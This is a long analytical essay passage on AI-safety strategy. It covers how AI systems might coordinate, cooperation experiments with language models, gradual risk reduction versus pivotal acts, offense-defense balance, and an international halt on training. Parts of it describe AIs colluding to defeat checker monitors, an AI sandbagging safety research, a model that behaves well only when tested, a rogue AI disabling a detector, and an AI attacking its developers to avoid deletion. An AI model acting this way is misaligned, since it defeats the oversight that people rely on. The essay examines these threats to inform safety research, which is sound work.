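AI systems might also coordinate without exchanging messages, by reasoning about how similar minds will choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

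But suppose an AI believes that the other player, a close relative, will make the same choice as it does with probability q. It then expects 3q points if it cooperates and q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q, if it defects. Cooperating looks better whenever q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Two copies of one model might well be confident enough that they will choose alike for each to cooperate. Critics of this reasoning say that one copy's decision can't affect the other's, so an AI that cooperates because of the resemblance only loses points. Philosophers have not settled who is right, and an advanced AI might reason either way. If it reasons from resemblance, blocking messages between copies won't make their choices independent.

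### Would superintelligences leave humans out?

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that if twenty superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, they would naturally cooperate with one another but not with people. They wouldn't need similar goals, only enough understanding of one another to know that each would keep a promise. Humans couldn't take part, he argues, because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so couldn't tell a binding promise from a false one.

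His example is a pair of AIs that people have tried to set against each other. One designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. The other checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs, without knowing what the checker wants. If the checker can confirm that the commitment is real, it has a good reason to approve the designs.

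Such a deal would defeat the hundred checkers, because their protection depends on each one reporting the fatal mistakes it finds.

Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences couldn't verify a commitment of this kind, so his argument may not apply to systems too weak to carry out a pivotal act alone. In an online exchange with Eric Drexler, he accepted that relatively weak AGIs might fail to cooperate, but asked how they could stop stronger ones, a question he also asks about other weak systems.

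Rivals can also combine against outsiders without special insight into each other's minds. European powers repeatedly fought one another but still divided most of Africa among themselves. Their rivalry would usually have failed to protect an African ruler who relied on it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw a more hopeful lesson from international relations, where small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. They think humanity might do the same even if most AGIs were misaligned. For example, an AGI that feared a rival might want human factories and armies on its side. People would have less of this influence as AI systems learned to run factories and fight wars without them.

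The two philosophers also worry about a danger that cooperating AIs would avoid, a long war among AGIs in which people die as bystanders. In their model of such a conflict, the leading AGI tries to disable a follower before the follower can defend itself. It succeeds if

A < L + D

where A is the time the leader needs to prepare its attack, L is how far the follower lags behind, and D is the time the follower needs to prepare a defence. Suppose an attack takes six days to prepare and a defence takes three. A follower that is sixty days behind loses, but one that is only two days behind is ready on the fifth day and survives.

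The model assumes that AGIs can't avoid conflict by bargaining, so it can't show how likely war is. But it describes a way for many systems to become one. The winner would probably be powerful enough to perform a pivotal act, whether or not anyone could direct it to do so.

### Drexler's diverse systems

Drexler, whose model of AI services divides work among many specialized systems, thinks people can arrange AI systems so that they don't conspire. He argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that collusion among advanced AIs isn't inevitable. Collusion is easiest for a few similar systems with shared histories and goals, especially if they deal with each other repeatedly and can succeed without everyone joining in. It is much harder for many systems with different training and opposed goals if one defector can ruin the scheme.

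Suppose a plot fails if any participant exposes it, and each system has an independent 90% chance of going along with it. Two systems then succeed 81% of the time, and twenty succeed only 12% of the time. If the twenty are copies that all decide alike, they succeed 90% of the time.

Drexler adds that developers have practical reasons to build diverse systems. Someone who wants a good answer can have several different systems compete to propose answers and others compete to find faults in them. A fixed model that treats each problem separately has no earlier cooperation to reciprocate. Developers can also train each system mainly on what its own task requires, so it may have little information about the others.

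He argues that some groups of advanced systems would not collude, though others still might. His argument depends on developers keeping their systems diverse, and Hubinger's point about the cost of training is a reason to expect that many won't. Ten critics derived from the same model may share its goals as well as its blind spots.

Systems that don't collude against people may still coordinate on people's behalf. In Drexler's scheme, AI systems compete to propose plans, people choose a plan with the help of AI advisers, and specialized systems carry it out. These systems all serve a plan that somebody has chosen, so they act together even while they compete. The whole organization might count as one capable system even though none of its parts does. Drexler might object, since he says neither the parts nor the whole amount to "a superintelligent AI".

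Separate owners with rival aims are a more natural source of independence. Competing companies don't want their systems working for each other, and neither do hostile armies. But rivals can sometimes both gain by cooperating. If two petrol stations let software set their prices, for example, both may earn more when the programs keep prices high. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites work by Calvano and colleagues in which learning programs came to collude in this way without being programmed to. Rival ownership therefore makes coordination less likely only where the owners' interests really conflict.

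### How language models cooperate in experiments

Experiments with current language models use simple games with imaginary stakes, and the models are much weaker than Yudkowsky's superintelligences. These experiments can still show how similarity and incentives affect cooperation.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games with five models. Each of six players starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everything they have left with probability p. Players can see what everyone contributed in earlier rounds. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

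Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, almost always by paying exactly 2 each per round. They didn't need to arrange this because they shared the same habit. The habit had little to do with the risk p, since the copies paid as much when p was zero and contributing couldn't help anyone. Three of the other four models also kept contributing at zero risk. When the researchers told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed almost nothing at zero risk. At a risk of only 10%, they still paid about an equal share, although contributing nothing would have earned them more on average.

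Shared habits could also make a whole group fail. Copies of Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds, then almost all of them paid nothing in the tenth. Their groups reached the target in only 2% of games, though every group would have succeeded if its members had repeated their ninth-round move.

A single Qwen player could cause a group of otherwise reliable players to fail. Five copies of Gemini with one copy of Qwen succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 usually contributed slightly more than necessary, so they could cover the shortfall. This resembles the weakest-link problem among AI developers, except that a group with a surplus could make up for its weakest member.

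Affonso tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games, in a reported 51,906 trials. In coordination games, where players mostly gain by making compatible choices, all the models did fairly well, scoring between 0.62 and 0.85 out of 1. They differed far more in games that tempt players to betray each other, where cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A model's developer was the best predictor of how much it cooperated. Anthropic's four most advanced models scored within 2.5 percentage points of one another, which fits Hubinger's expectation that similar training produces similar systems. But cooperation among small OpenAI models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive releases, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. So two systems that cooperate today might stop after an update.

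Cooperation could also collapse near the end of a game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate.

These results provide little evidence about how the most advanced models treat one another, because Affonso tested nine of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, only against scripted opponents and only once in each condition. The trials reported for the two parts of the experiment also add up to about 57,900, which is more than the stated total.

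How much a model can remember may also affect whether it cooperates. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports average cooperation rates over three runs of four social dilemmas, games in which individual and group interests conflict. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, cooperated 99.1% of the time with a history of one round but 25.3% of the time with a history of 80. The decline was uneven, and results varied widely between runs. Gemma-3-12B, another small model, cooperated almost all the time at every history length. A longer history can therefore greatly reduce cooperation among some models while leaving it intact among others.

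### What follows if they coordinate, and if they don't

Suppose thirty weak systems come to share a plan that could end the danger from AI. If people direct the plan, there is a good case for counting the group as one capable system. The group would then satisfy the claim that a capable system must exist, even though no individual program would.

If the systems follow a plan of their own, they might together have enough power for a pivotal act, but their operators could not direct them to perform one. The group would therefore not be a capable system in the required sense. Each of thirty companies might believe it controlled a harmless assistant while the assistants pursued something that none of the companies wanted. Anyone who relies on weak systems because each is safe alone also needs a reason to think that they won't work together.

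If the systems remain uncoordinated, the limits on combining separate efforts apply, and the systems cannot take any indivisible step that none of them can take alone.

Similar systems can also make the same mistakes without sharing a plan. In the example of the hundred checkers, suppose there is a 10% chance that the model behind all of them has a flaw that makes every check useless. The world's chance of avoiding disaster then falls from 99% to about 93%, and adding more copies of the same checker can't raise it above about 94%.

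Checkers with different designs and training would be less likely to share such a flaw and would find it harder to conspire. But training several advanced systems would cost more than copying one.

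## Could the danger be reduced gradually, with no single pivotal act?

The danger from AI might also fall gradually, through many improvements that each make a catastrophe a little less likely. Paul Christiano defended this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided and wrote that "no particular act needs to be pivotal" for the risk to fall greatly.

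Christiano shares much of Yudkowsky's alarm. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and permanently take control from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also thinks AI could go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it beyond recognition within years, or even months. But he expects weaker systems to come first. He thinks that by the time any AI can overpower humanity with molecular machines, other AI systems will have either killed people in more ordinary ways or radically sped up human research.

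Christiano also objects to the power that a pivotal act would require. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a company gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it for a limited purpose, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano points out that the same power would let the company dictate a new world order, so states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world in secret and how effectively governments would respond. Persuading governments to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

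### Research, demonstrations and free energy

Christiano thinks aligned AI systems could reduce the risk from unaligned ones by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up resources that an unaligned AI would need to grow.

Christiano expects AI systems to help with alignment research by generating ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes, at first only in a small way. He thinks this help will begin well before AI can double the pace of AI research, and that by the time it can, it will also greatly accelerate alignment work. Alignment might still fall behind, since the same systems will help people build more powerful AI. But his point weakens the argument that self-improving AI must become lethal while alignment research stands still. He also expects people to be able to check the AI's work, because in nearly every field verifying a result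 is much easier than producing one.

This research requires no shared plan, since laboratories can publish their results and build on one another's. Getting every developer to use the results is harder. If a method makes a system safe but doubles its cost, some developers will be tempted to skip it. Research that makes safety cheaper could therefore matter as much as research that makes it more reliable. One critic of the term "pivotal act" expects developers to want some kinds of alignment because aligned systems may perform better, but doesn't claim that this incentive would be enough.

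Demonstrating the danger works by changing people's decisions. Suppose an AI helps researchers build a small model that behaves well when it detects a test and cheats otherwise. A developer who sees this may delay a release or pay for better tests. Any laboratory can produce such evidence, and any developer can act on it without consulting the others. But if each developer is willing to slow down only when its rivals do, they need an agreement. In 2019, Christiano thought humanity had about even odds of responding well to such a challenge, and the COVID-19 pandemic made him less confident.

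"Free energy" here means unclaimed resources and opportunities. An AI that escaped its developer's control might break into poorly protected computers, make easy profits on financial markets, or earn money from work that few others can do. If aligned systems have already secured the computers, found the profitable trades and taken the work at low prices, the escaped AI will have to compete for them and will grow more slowly.

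Ordinary competition uses up free energy without any coordination. A program that profits from a price difference between two markets also removes the difference, so a rogue AI that arrives later can't exploit it. This offers less protection against an AI that can build its own factories and doesn't need markets. It also works only if the systems that use up the resources are aligned. Otherwise, people will have handed their computers and money to misaligned systems.

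### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later developed a similar view in more detail in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He argues that people should use advanced AI systems to get better at making new AI safe, judging how risky it is, and restraining its development when necessary.

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. In the safety loop, AI systems that are safe to use help people make the next, more capable systems safe. The safety loop has to move faster than the capability loop or slow it down. If AI does most of the work of making AI more powerful while alignment research still depends mainly on people, he expects people to lose control quickly unless they restrain development for a long time. He considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety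 and devotes his next essay to it.

AI could also strengthen the world outside the laboratories. It could prove mathematically that important software is secure, watch for rogue systems, detect attempts to manipulate people, and speed up vaccine development. AI negotiators could look for agreements that suit rival developers, and monitoring devices inside chips could help verify that everyone complied. Carlsmith includes free energy on his list but doubts that safety efforts should focus on it.

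He argues, citing Christiano and *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, that a very large number of people and AI systems could make these improvements without any of them doing anything dramatic, and he suggests calling this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". Much of the work, such as repairing software, can proceed without a shared plan, but an agreement to stop at a certain level of capability requires one.

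Carlsmith also explains how the proposal might fail. People may be unable to tell whether an AI's safety research is good. An AI that seeks power may deliberately do that research badly while doing everything else well. The abilities needed for safety research may arrive later than those that speed up AI development, and companies may devote too little time or money to safety.

A commenter objected that Carlsmith's simple model includes only one developer, whereas humanity's survival depends on how safely every developer works. Carlsmith replied that an earlier essay had covered multiple developers and that he had left them out to keep the model simple. The omission matters for gradual risk reduction because rapid safety progress at the most careful laboratory does not help a careless one unless the results spread.

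### How quickly the risk has to fall

Whether gradual improvement does better than a pivotal act depends mainly on how fast the danger declines. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe this year. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the chances of catastrophe in successive years, each calculated on the assumption that the world has survived until then. The chance of surviving n years is

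(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

| Yearly risk, starting at 10% | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Halves each year | 81% in the long run |
| Stays at 10% for three years, then a pivotal act ends it | 73% in the long run |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 36% in the long run |
| Never falls | 4% after thirty years |

The gradual route is better than the pivotal act if the risk halves each year, about as good if it falls by a third each year, and much worse if it falls by only a tenth.

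These results follow from the sum of the yearly risks. If the risk starts at r and falls by a fraction d each year, the sum is r/d, and the long-run chance of survival is roughly e^(−r/d) as long as r is small. With a starting risk of 10%, halving the risk each year gives a sum of 0.2, compared with 0.3 for three years at a constant 10%. Cutting the risk by a tenth each year gives a sum of 1, about the same as waiting ten years for a pivotal act.

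An attempt at a pivotal act may also be dangerous. If it carries a 20% chance of killing everyone, the chance of survival drops from 73% to 58%. Reducing the danger gradually, by a fifth each year, would then give a slightly better chance of 60%.

But gradual reduction has to continue until almost no risk is left, because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to disaster if it never ends. If the risk halves each year until it reaches 1% and then stays there, the chance of surviving a century is about 31%.

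One reader of Christiano's essay compared gradual safety to an idea from research on ageing, that people could live indefinitely if medicine added more than a year to their life expectancy every year. Safety work might likewise postpone the danger by more than a year every year. Another participant thought people could plausibly achieve this without help from AI, and that AI would improve their chances. Neither gave a measurement of the actual rate, and the comparison with a pivotal act depends on that rate.

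### What if one system starts to pull ahead?

Slow improvements may not be enough when an AI system, or group of systems, begins to grow faster than everything else. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that the world must be protected at that moment, and that every proposal that seemed able to protect it looked much like a pivotal act. The commenter expected even small differences in growth rates to produce enormous differences in power, because AI would improve faster than its discoveries could spread. If one project doubles its resources every four weeks and the rest of the world doubles its own every five, the project will gain a sixfold advantage in a year and a 37-fold advantage in two.

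Somebody replied that outgrowing the rest of the world for long is hard, because trade makes growth much easier but also enriches the trading partners. The "Asian Tigers", such as South Korea and Taiwan, grew faster than the world economy in the late twentieth century but slowed once they had nearly caught up with other rich countries. Tesla could grow its revenue by an average of 50% a year for a decade because it started with a tiny share of the car market. A car company that refused to trade with anyone could hardly have grown.

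These examples show why a business cannot easily do without its customers and suppliers. They are weaker evidence about an AI that copies itself onto stolen computers, because theft gives the victim nothing in return. Such an AI will have more trouble breaking away if there is little free energy, which here means few poorly protected computers to steal.

Christiano's position depends heavily on his expectation that takeoff will be continuous. One reader who found his point clarifying still thought that the sharper the takeoff, the more good outcomes would depend on pivotal acts, and asked whether any small actions could add up to enough in a sudden one. If superintelligence appeared within seconds of a discovery, people would have no time to make further improvements. Only protection already in place could help, and it would have to withstand something far stronger than anything its designers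 had seen.

### Is attack easier than defence?

Gradual protection is also harder if attackers have a natural advantage. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "many-to-one" problem, in which defenders must secure many weak points while an attacker needs to find only one.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined in 2022 what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs. He concentrates on attacks that come before society has strengthened its defences. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, recommended Byrnes's work in a comment on *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* because it discusses how to defend against what Herd sees as the biggest risk, humanity's own nuclear weapons. An AI would not have to design or build any weapons to set off a nuclear war, and it might need to deceive only a few people in the right positions.

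Some of the attacker's advantages are physical. It is easier to release a large amount of energy in a chosen place than to build something that can withstand it. People also have weaknesses that an AI doesn't share, such as the need to breathe. If an AI made the air unbreathable, people would have to spend enormous sums on sealed shelters.

Technology can also favour defenders. A comment under *The offense-defense balance rarely changes* gives the example of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. People widely assumed it was impossible until researchers invented it in the 1970s, and online commerce now depends on it. AI might similarly help defenders by proving that programs have no security flaws.

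Some people hope for a similar change in biology, where they think attackers now have the advantage. According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt. 1*, this is the purpose of OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense. The article says that making defence cheaper has much merit, but that the idea is popular because of a widespread misunderstanding. An advantage in attack also tends not to last between states, because rivals copy one another's weapons, though a state must survive the first attack to do so.

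Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* examines when a pivotal act would have to come before any attack. The usual argument is that nobody can defeat a hostile superintelligence once it is running, so somebody must prevent it from being switched on. Tyre observes that this argument depends on features of the usual example, in which a superintelligence builds weapons with nanotechnology. If conflicts between superintelligences lacked those features and the takeoff were decentralized, a pre-emptive act might not be necessary. For example, a secret weapon that killed everyone at once would leave no time to respond, but defenders could resist a slow campaign of theft and sabotage while it was happening.

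The first hostile systems might also attack while they are still weak. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that an AI that expects its developers to delete it might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. Others might overestimate their strength or want something less than control of the world. If these early attacks failed, they would show defenders which weaknesses to fix and would probably convince more people of the danger than any laboratory demonstration. Both effects would help reduce the danger gradually.

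### Herd's argument about proliferation

In 2024, Herd argued that solving alignment might not be enough to save humanity. He expects the first AGIs to follow the orders of whoever controls them. In a fairly slow takeoff, an early AGI could not melt the world's GPUs with microscopic machines. To stop rival projects, its owners would have to sabotage them through hacking and then monitor everyone for new ones. This might fail or start a nuclear war. Herd thinks they probably wouldn't try, so AGIs capable of improving themselves would spread. Eventually, somebody would order one to hide, improve itself and take over.

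He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, in which the first to attack wins and the game is not repeated. An attacker could build factories underground or far from Earth until it was strong enough. Better alignment would not prevent this, since every AI in the scenario already does what its owner wants.

As in the earlier example of fifty developers, a growing number of owners could cancel out gains in safety. Ten owners who each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe produce a yearly risk of about 10%. If safeguards halve each owner's risk every year while the number of owners doubles, the yearly risk stays close to 10%, and the chance of surviving thirty years is only about 5%.

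One reader thought Herd's premises conflicted. If the first attacker could win, a pivotal act should also be feasible, because an attacker who couldn't stop others from building AI would not stay in control. The reply was that a successful act might still be difficult and bloody, that careful people might put it off until it became bloodier, and that the worst person might do it first.

Other readers questioned the attacker's advantage. One doubted it was so large outside biotechnology. Another expected each owner to have a superhuman adviser that would warn against fighting for total victory if this was likely to end in disaster. A rational owner would heed that warning, but one who was desperate or expected to be attacked anyway might not.

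Herd acknowledged that nuclear deterrence has prevented a similar disaster so far, but with only nine nuclear powers. A reader suggested that more participants could strengthen deterrence, because an aggressor would face a larger alliance. But nobody can retaliate against an attacker they can't find. Herd thought humanity could survive for a time if a few governments controlled all the AGIs, but not indefinitely unless those AGIs found new ways to cooperate. His remaining hope was that governments would see the danger and jointly halt the spread of AGI.

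Of Christiano's proposals, using up free energy would help most against Herd's danger, because a hidden AI would have to grow in a world where other systems already owned and guarded most resources. Demonstrating the danger could discourage careless owners, but not those who meant to cause harm.

### Can small reductions make a pivotal difference?

Arbital does not count raising the chance of a good future from 50% to 51% as pivotal, so its definition excludes most of what Christiano recommends. Small contributions can still have a large combined effect, as with the hundred checkers. In the yearly-risk model, suppose a hundred equal contributions together make each year's risk half the previous year's, with each contribution reducing it by about 0.7%. The chance of surviving thirty years then rises from 4% to 81%. Removing any single contribution would lower that 81% by about 0.12 percentage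 points.

Together, the contributions would therefore bring about a pivotal outcome without a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's reason for a strict definition still applies to anyone deciding what to work on, because a large combined effect doesn't show that a particular project contributed to it.

A critic of the term "pivotal act" compared AI safety to the safety of a nuclear power station. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but most of a power station's safety comes from many layers of protection that keep one failure from leading to another. The critic also challenged the term's supporters to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. A defender replied that AGI would be a new kind of event, so the lack of earlier examples is weak evidence. The defender added that relying on general rules about complex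 systems could be fatal if AGI is an exception.

The power station is a good example of how small protections add up, but one operator can install all of them, and a regulator can close a station that lacks them. Nobody has comparable authority over every AI project in the world.

### How capable would the systems have to be?

Reducing the danger gradually might still require very capable AI. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can radically improve the world's safety but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people take against them. Stronger precautions would widen this range. It might also differ by task, so AI could help rival developers negotiate before it could do good alignment research.

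Yudkowsky's comparison with "nonwet water" implies that no such sweet spot exists for world-saving work. Carlsmith understands MIRI's leaders to favour enhancing human intelligence first and letting the enhanced humans solve alignment, which would probably require a long pause in AI development. Even if the sweet spot exists, AI may pass through it too quickly for people to benefit. Carlsmith suggests that a pause might be most valuable while AI is in the sweet spot, because AI could use the extra time to do a great deal of safety work. But he admits that people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race towards disaster and stop at the last moment.

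Christiano expects useful systems before extremely dangerous ones because a fast, cheap AI can transform the world before it understands most subjects better than people do. He also expects early systems to complete impressive projects by learning many smaller tasks and combining those skills in large collaborations, at first with many people involved. No single participant would have to be able to do the whole project.

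Whether the collaboration amounts to a capable system depends on how it is organized. A million copies working under one company's orders would probably count as a single system, but separate assistants in fifty laboratories that only read one another's published results would not. Using up free energy across the economy would naturally involve many systems with different owners. If one company's AI did all of this, that company would have the kind of power that Christiano objects to.

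Many systems might collude against people, but Christiano thinks Yudkowsky pays too much attention to what the AIs would have reason to do. Developers could train one AI to find convincing objections to another's proposals and keep selecting the versions that do this best. He also expects early AI systems to be too messy to understand one another by reading code, so they would have to judge each other mainly by behaviour, as people do. This makes the secret commitments in Yudkowsky's example less likely at first, though it doesn't stop similar systems from making the same mistakes.

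In a continuous takeoff, many projects could build capable systems at about the same time, so such systems might well exist by the time the danger was over. But if weaker systems had already provided most of the protection, the world would not have needed a capable one to become safe.

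## Could states and companies achieve the same outcome together?

People may share a plan even when their AI systems do not. For example, fifty governments could agree to shut down dangerous projects, using AI systems that never communicate with each other and do little more than sort inspection reports. Such an agreement might need much less from AI than the pivotal acts Yudkowsky describes.

Critch argued for this approach in two 2022 posts. The first argues against planning a pivotal act, and the second describes a way for many institutions to bring about the same result, each doing part of it.

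### Why Critch opposes planning a pivotal act

Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) is about developers who plan to use a safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. They might wipe competitors' data, send tiny robots to destroy hardware, run automated media campaigns to get companies closed by legal means, or threaten rivals until they stop. Critch had heard dozens of people argue for such plans and had met at least a dozen who were serious about them.

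Critch agrees that an unsafe AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build one if the world allows other projects to continue. But he denies that the first group to build a safe AGI must therefore attack the others. He thinks a company approaching AGI will probably develop other surprising abilities first, which it can show to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself at the last minute.

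Critch thinks planning to use force does harm long before anyone uses it. Employees change jobs and carry news of the plan to other companies. Rivals then fear for their hardware, and for their own safety if an attack goes wrong. They also have a reason to reach AGI first, either to protect themselves or to carry out their own pivotal act. A company that expects an attack next year is unlikely to spend six months on extra tests, so the plan could increase the risk of the disaster it is supposed to prevent.

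The company would also suffer. It would have to hire people who could tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with them. As the team grew, its members would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that employees willing to break the law for the greater good might steal the AGI and use it against their own company. If the team acquired a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to act before competitors could defend themselves.

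Critch thinks humanity should be able to destroy hardware quickly in an emergency, for example if an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers planning to do this themselves.

These arguments show that planning a pivotal act has costs, but not that the costs exceed the benefits. Suppose humanity has a 30% chance of survival if no company plans a pivotal act. One company's plan has a chance s of success, and if it fails, the fear and racing it has caused leave humanity with only a 20% chance. The overall chance of survival is then

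s + 0.2(1 − s)

which exceeds 30% only if s is above 12.5%. Someone who expects the plan to work one time in three should support it despite the harm Critch describes. Someone who gives it one chance in fifty should not.

The decision also depends on how likely the alternative is to work. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* wrote that people who discuss pivotal acts usually imagine a world where they are worried about AGI and most organizations aren't. The commenter argued that telling them this is a job for the United Nations doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. The commenter attributed their disagreement with Critch to greater pessimism about persuading global institutions, not to a logical mistake.

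Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, while a ruler of the world would need no special technology. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and needs more of one if it has less of the other. If this is right, the AI capability needed for a pivotal outcome depends partly on how much governments are willing to do.

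### An immune system against rogue AI

To show what a pivotal process might look like, Critch imagines an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, is much more secure. A worldwide network of emitters can also destroy any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI, using non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses. He asks readers to assume that this would make the world safe so that he can discuss how people might bring it about.

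If one institution imposed the immune system on everybody, that would be a pivotal act. Companies could instead design and build the emitters, and various states could install them on their own territory, which would be a pivotal process. Critch considers this second route safer because the world would not change all at once. He also thinks it would be easier, because nobody would cause alarm by preparing to change the world alone. He acknowledges that this would require solving a great many coordination problems, and he doesn't predict that humanity will succeed.

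Yudkowsky replied by asking whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs would rewrite the world's software so that nobody could break in, even through hardware flaws. He also asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to take part. He wrote that he had used the example of burning all GPUs in order to be frank about how frightening such measures are. A vague plan can sound gentler simply because it leaves out the frightening parts, and nobody can judge whether it is gentler until somebody fills in the details.

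In the discussion that followed, one commenter argued that engineers can already make some systems practically impossible to hack, without help from a superhuman AI. Such a system runs code that nobody can change and accepts very few kinds of input. It may also include three separate computers that check one another's results. Another commenter replied that a detector of rogue AI could not be so simple, since it would need frequent updates and large amounts of data from other computers. A rogue AI might break into the detector and silence the alarm until it had disabled the emitters or moved to computers they couldn't reach.

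The first commenter also suspected that a non-nuclear pulse would still need an explosive warhead, which would make each emitter a kind of missile. False alarms would then be very serious. If the system watched ten billion devices and mistook one in a million for a rogue AI each year, it would attack 10,000 harmless devices annually. Firing an emitter from the United States at a suspected AI in China or Russia could start a war.

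Yudkowsky is right that dividing a forceful act among many institutions doesn't remove the force, but Critch's point that it matters who uses it still stands. A burglar and a police officer with a warrant may both carry a computer out of an office, but only the burglar gives the neighbours a reason to arm themselves. States that had agreed to install the emitters would have less reason to race than companies that expected a rival to attack them. A country that had not agreed would still see the emitters as a threat.

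Some parts of the immune system are also much better suited to being built piecemeal than others. Each improvement in computer security helps the country that makes it, whatever other countries do. But emitters offer little protection against a rogue AI in a country without them, so they would work only if almost every government took part or some governments were willing to fire across borders.

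### What changed MIRI's mind

Yudkowsky had argued that nothing people could do without AI would be enough to end the danger. But in March 2023, he called in *TIME* magazine for governments to impose an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the computations that produce advanced AI systems. MIRI began to shift its focus from technical research to policy and communications in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024, according to its 2025 report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

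MIRI said it had previously placed much more hope in solving the problem with aligned AI, because a worldwide halt would so obviously be difficult to enforce. It changed its mind because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. At a US Senate forum on AI, for example, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking participants how likely they thought AI was to cause a doomsday scenario. MIRI still considered this kind of policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

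MIRI had changed its estimate of what people might be willing to do, but it had not discovered a weak AI that could end the danger. A worldwide halt takes enormous power, as Yudkowsky says any sufficient act must, but governments would supply that power instead of an AI.

### The terms of a worldwide halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains the full text of such an agreement. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

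The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Both would sit on an executive council that made decisions unanimously, and a technical body would track chips, inspect sites and monitor training. The limits on training would depend on how many arithmetic operations it uses.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring required |
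| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The agreement would also prohibit anyone from using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. These limits are strict, since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

The agreement relies on controlling hardware because inspectors can find chips more easily than software. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used in AI, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach the monitored level and four years to reach the prohibited one. Someone with 5,000 hidden H100s could reach the prohibited level in five days, so the coalition would have to find existing chips as well as track new ones. New chips are easier to track because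 Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines TSMC needs.

Limits on hardware would soon become ineffective if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after about two and a half years, one H100 could do what took 16 when the agreement began. Most home computers have between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity, so they would reach the same level one or two years later.

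Scher and colleagues doubt that anybody could monitor every home computer, and think it would be wrong to try. The agreement therefore restricts research on better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across many places. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. This approach is their answer to Yudkowsky's worry that ever smaller projects will be able to destroy the world. It would fail if somebody invented a very different kind of AI that needed little computing power from the start.

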